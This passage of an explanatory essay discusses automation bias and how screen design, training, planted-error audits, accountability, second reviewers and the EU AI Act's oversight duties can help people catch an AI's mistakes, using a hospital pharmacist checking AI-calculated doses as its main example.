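| Requires a check of the patient's weight when the two doses differ by more than 20%. | None from experiments, though disagreement makes an error more likely if the two judgements are independent. | 20% is a sensible threshold, and staff don't just click through. |
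| If the disagreement remains, shows one AI's case for each dose, side by side. | Debate improved lay people's judgements in Carro and colleagues' experiment. | It helps experts who can already see the patient's record. |

The first step, recording your own judgement before seeing the AI's, matters most because even experts can abandon their judgement once they see what the AI suggests. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. This is good evidence that experts need protection from wrong suggestions, but not that recording a judgement first protects them.

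The screen would fail if the pharmacist copied the weight from the record to work out her own dose. She would also get 770 milligrams and be reassured by the match. The screen should therefore prompt her to estimate the patient's weight before it shows the recorded one. To avoid alert fatigue, the hospital could reserve the full procedure for drugs where an overdose is dangerous. If that meant 20 prescriptions a day and each took an extra minute, the procedure would add 20 minutes of work a day.

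A screen for legal work would need different checks. *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* reports that a judge fined two US lawyers $5,000 for filing a document written by ChatGPT that cited fake sources. Software can look up every cited case in a legal database and block the filing if one is missing, so this check needn't depend on the lawyer's vigilance. Checking whether a real case supports the argument is harder to automate. Before showing the AI's summary, the screen could open the judgment at the cited passage and ask the lawyer to write one sentence about what the court decided. This step borrows from cognitive forcing, and its value in legal work is conjecture.

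## Can training and working rules keep people checking?

Even with a well-designed screen, whether the pharmacist checks the AI's work also depends on her and on how the hospital organises her work. Training could teach her that AI makes mistakes, help her recognise where it makes them, or preserve her ability to find one unaided. A course can achieve one of these aims without the others. For example, someone who can explain why chatbots make things up may still miss a wrong dose.

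### Teaching people that AI makes mistakes

Trials of teaching AI literacy have had mixed results. Tully and colleagues found that people who know less about AI tend to feel more awe at it, but this correlation can't show that teaching people about AI changes what they do.

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian school students to read one of two texts. One briefly introduced ChatGPT, and the other also covered how it works, its limitations and how to use it wisely. The students then solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong.

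| | Brief introduction | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right recommendations rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |

Only the rise in rejections was statistically reliable. Together, the figures imply that students who read the full text made the right choice about whether to use a recommendation 57.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the others. The text seems to have made them warier of ChatGPT without making them better at spotting its mistakes. But the groups were very small, and the full text took only about three minutes longer to read. It also didn't reliably make students feel better informed about ChatGPT's limitations, so it may have been a poor lesson.

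Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce overreliance. In one, Chiang and Yin warned people that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar kinds of data. A warning about where to expect errors may be more useful than a general warning that errors happen.

Longer teaching looks more promising. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how chatbots work and fail, with practice at judging and improving chatbot answers. Two days later, the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Half of the suggested prompts left out important information, so they tended to produce poor answers. After using one of these prompts, pupils who had attended the workshop asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for other pupils. They were also better at judging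 whether the chatbot's answers were correct.

The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to their timetables, so the groups may have differed from the start. The analysis of 116 pupils left out another 27 who attended the workshop but missed the test. The study also can't show whether the habit lasted longer than two days.

Asking people how much they learned is a poor substitute for testing them. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes a lesson in which people act as a language model in training. Participants rated their AI literacy higher afterwards than a control group did, but trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups (0.43 and 0.37 points).

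AI errors can still mislead people who have had substantial training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and their preferred diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5%. Since every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

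### Practising on the AI's mistakes

People can learn more from experiencing a machine's failures than from being warned about them. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 23 engineering students supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, about half of the students also experienced two faults for which the aid raised no alarm.

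In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. When the aid missed another fault later, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group seems to have learned from the aid's first miss what the others had learned in training.

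But the training didn't seem to help students catch wrong diagnoses. For the last fault, the aid raised an alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of students carried out the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, wrong diagnoses in training made people check diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not make them watch more closely for missed alarms. The samples were tiny, but both results suggest that people learn to check for the kind of failure they met in training. If that applies to pharmacies, practice at spotting wrong weights won't necessarily make the pharmacist look for missed drug interactions, so her training should include both.

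People can look at the right information and still act on a wrong diagnosis. About a fifth of the students who carried out the wrong repair had opened every reading they needed to disprove the diagnosis. They may have misread the evidence or given it too little weight.

Practice can also make people distrust an AI too much. In *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), 234 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI. Some first practised "debugging" the AI on eight reviews. They corrected its highlighting of important words, said whether its verdict was right, and received immediate feedback. Afterwards they relied on the AI less, but were no better at telling when to rely on it.

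The AI was wrong on half of the practice reviews, which could have made it seem worse than it was. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, also found that bad experiences with an aid affect people more than good ones. Frequent errors therefore give trainees practice at checking but also a false impression of the AI. Telling trainees the real error rate might help.

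Knowing the subject seems to offer some protection against an AI's mistakes. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public made decisions about teaching with advice from an AI. When the AI gave a wrong verdict without an explanation, the tutors were still wrong 66% of the time, compared with 75.5% for the public.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. This is reasonable if "prevent" means "eliminate", but the missed alarms show that training can greatly reduce a particular error, at least the first time it occurs.

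### Keeping the skill to find an error

A pharmacist who expects mistakes must still be able to find them, and relying on an AI might weaken that ability. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), an MIT study presented at a conference in 2026, followed 67 people for four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed the same items with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and then judged new items alone.

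The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points while people were using it. But when people judged new items alone straight afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of the decline was on fake items.

MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes this as a decline from before the study started, which would suggest a lasting loss of skill. The best measure of any lasting loss is people's accuracy at the start of each session, before they used the chatbot. It fell by 6.8 points, which could be due to chance. People may have been tired after the chatbot conversations, or got used to someone else doing the checking, and then partly recovered between sessions.

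The study also had no group that worked without AI, so boredom or harder items in later sessions could explain some of the decline. Rani and colleagues had removed the items their AI misclassified before the study began, so participants had little reason to doubt it. About a quarter of them nevertheless came to feel that the chatbot was teaching them to spot fake news.

Studies of learning do compare people who use AI with people who don't. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 pupils in Turkey, in which some practised maths with a program much like ChatGPT and others used only their textbooks and notes. Unrestricted access to the AI harmed learning. Desmarais (2026), in *Using AI for basic tasks damages a person’s intellect*, reports another study in which people who used AI for basic maths and reading questions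 did worse than people who didn't. That title is dramatic for an effect that researchers measured after about ten minutes of use.

These results show people failing to learn a skill rather than losing one, so they apply better to trainee pharmacists than to experienced ones. For professionals, Medical Economics cites the doctors discussed earlier, who perform colonoscopies with AI and whose performance declined when they worked without it.

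An AI that asks questions might do less harm than one that gives answers. In the MIT study, people whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to be better afterwards at spotting fake news without AI (a correlation of 0.29). But Rani and colleagues examined about 20 conversational strategies, so some were likely to look helpful by chance. The Decoder's *Just ten minutes of using AI as an answer machine* reports that the researchers who ran the ten-minute experiment think question-asking AI and limits on use are only "band-aids". They want developers to build systems that encourage independence and sometimes withhold help. A hospital could also have its pharmacists work out some doses each week without AI, which would keep them in practice and reveal any decline in skill.

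### Planting errors on purpose

As an AI improves, its reviewers get less practice at finding errors and may also get worse at noticing the few that remain. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Airport security has the same problem, since almost no bags contain a weapon. Screening software therefore adds fake images of weapons to some X-rays of real bags, and afterwards shows screeners whether they spotted the weapon.

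A hospital could do something similar. Suppose the AI makes one error in every 1,000 prescriptions and a pharmacist reviews 200 a day. She sees about one error a week, and if she misses it, nobody may ever find out. If the hospital adds 20 wrong doses to every 1,000 real prescriptions, she also sees about four planted errors a day, and her workload grows by only 2%. Software tells her which planted errors she missed and stops them from reaching patients.

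If she catches 14 of the 20, her measured detection rate is 70%. With so few cases, her true rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. If she still catches 70% after five weeks and 100 planted errors, the range narrows to 60–78%. She would need about two years to encounter 100 real errors, and the hospital still wouldn't know how many she had missed. The hospital can therefore use planted errors to estimate *d*, the chance that a check finds an error, which it needs to apply the earlier rule for deciding when to check.

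Errors would still be rare, at only about 2% of the prescriptions, so the feedback might matter more than the extra errors. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that brief practice sessions with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets when they became rare again. The pharmacist could begin each shift with ten practice prescriptions, half of them wrong. Searching an image is quite different from judging a dose, so a hospital should test this before relying on it.

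This kind of practice may also make people more prone to seeing errors that aren't there, so the hospital should count how many correct doses she rejects. The planted errors also need to resemble real ones. If all 20 are wrong weights, a 70% detection rate is little evidence of how often she would miss a drug interaction. The hospital also can't plant kinds of error that nobody has recognised yet, which is a serious limitation when an AI's reasoning is too difficult for its reviewers to follow.

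### Accountability, second reviewers and time

People check automated advice more carefully when they expect to answer for their accuracy. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that people made fewer errors with an automated aid when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The researchers concluded that people missed problems because their vigilance lapsed, and followed wrong advice because they failed to take other information into account and believed the aid had better judgement. This supports the concern that people accept an AI's mistakes partly because they think its judgement is better than their own.

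How carefully people check depends partly on what they are held accountable for. A hospital that tracks how many prescriptions each pharmacist approves per hour gives her a reason to check less, whatever its policy on accuracy. Requiring her to write a justification when she overrules the AI, but not when she approves its dose, probably has the same effect. The hospital could instead ask her to explain a random sample of her approvals and overrides. Payment with feedback also made people more careful in Shaw and Nave's reasoning experiments, though they still accepted most of the AI's wrong answers.

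A second reviewer helps most when the two people make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of errors. If their mistakes are independent, only 9% of errors will get past both. But suppose 20% of errors come with an explanation convincing enough to fool everyone, and each reviewer independently misses 12.5% of the rest. Each still misses 30% overall, but about 21% now get past both, so the second reviewer catches less than a third of the errors the first misses.

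Reviewers should therefore work separately, and ideally one of them should decide on a dose without seeing the AI's. Putting people in a team isn't enough, since *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals.

Reserving time for checks should help because complacency occurs when other tasks compete for attention. The pharmacist shouldn't have to answer the phone during that time. But more time doesn't guarantee better decisions. In Puppart and Aru's experiment, students who took longer accepted fewer wrong recommendations but rejected more right ones. These were correlations, and people may take longer because they are already suspicious.

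### What EU law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act names automation bias explicitly. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limitations
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
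- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system safely.

When a system identifies someone remotely, for example by their face, at least two competent people must usually confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the new dates. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety laws. A dosing system that counts as a medical device would probably fall under the later date.

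The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14, but it lets the European Commission limit some of the Act's requirements, including those in Article 14, for products that other EU laws regulate at least as strictly. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which products and requirements this covers.

A separate duty to promote AI literacy has applied since February 2025 and covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. Article 4 of the *EU AI Act* originally required organisations to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Since 27 July 2026, they have only had to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, without guaranteeing that anyone reaches a particular level. The European Union justified the change partly by the burden on smaller companies.

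*Digital Omnibus on AI* describes this as a change from a duty of result to a duty of effort. That slightly exaggerates the difference, because the original text already required only an organisation's best efforts. But neither version requires anyone to test whether staff catch errors, and the experiments suggest that awareness alone is a weak safeguard. All the students in Bahner and colleagues' experiment knew their aid could fail, but most of those who had only been warned missed its first failure.

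### Do oversight rules ask too much of people?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. Green also thinks the policies can do harm by making a flawed algorithm seem safe because a person is in charge, and by letting governments and software companies shift the blame to that person when something goes wrong. A pharmacist with 200 prescriptions to review and no practical way to check the AI's modelling could easily be blamed for its mistakes.

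One reply is that training and working conditions can improve how well people oversee an AI. In experiments, people made fewer errors after they had experienced missed alarms, when they were accountable for accuracy, and when they were paid and given feedback. Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act also place duties on the companies that design AI systems and the organisations that use them, so the law doesn't rely only on the overseer's willpower. But organisations have to create these conditions, and most of the evidence comes from short experiments with students or online participants.

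Green's proposal is compatible with much of this reply. Green wants a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before adopting it. Green also wants the public to be able to review and approve the agency's decision. Planted errors could supply part of the evidence about oversight. Suppose a hospital plants 20 realistic wrong doses. If its pharmacists catch 14, the hospital can decide whether that is good enough. If they catch only three, it shouldn't count their approval as a safeguard, and should look for a check that depends less on vigilance, such as software that compares each patient's recorded weight with previous measurements.
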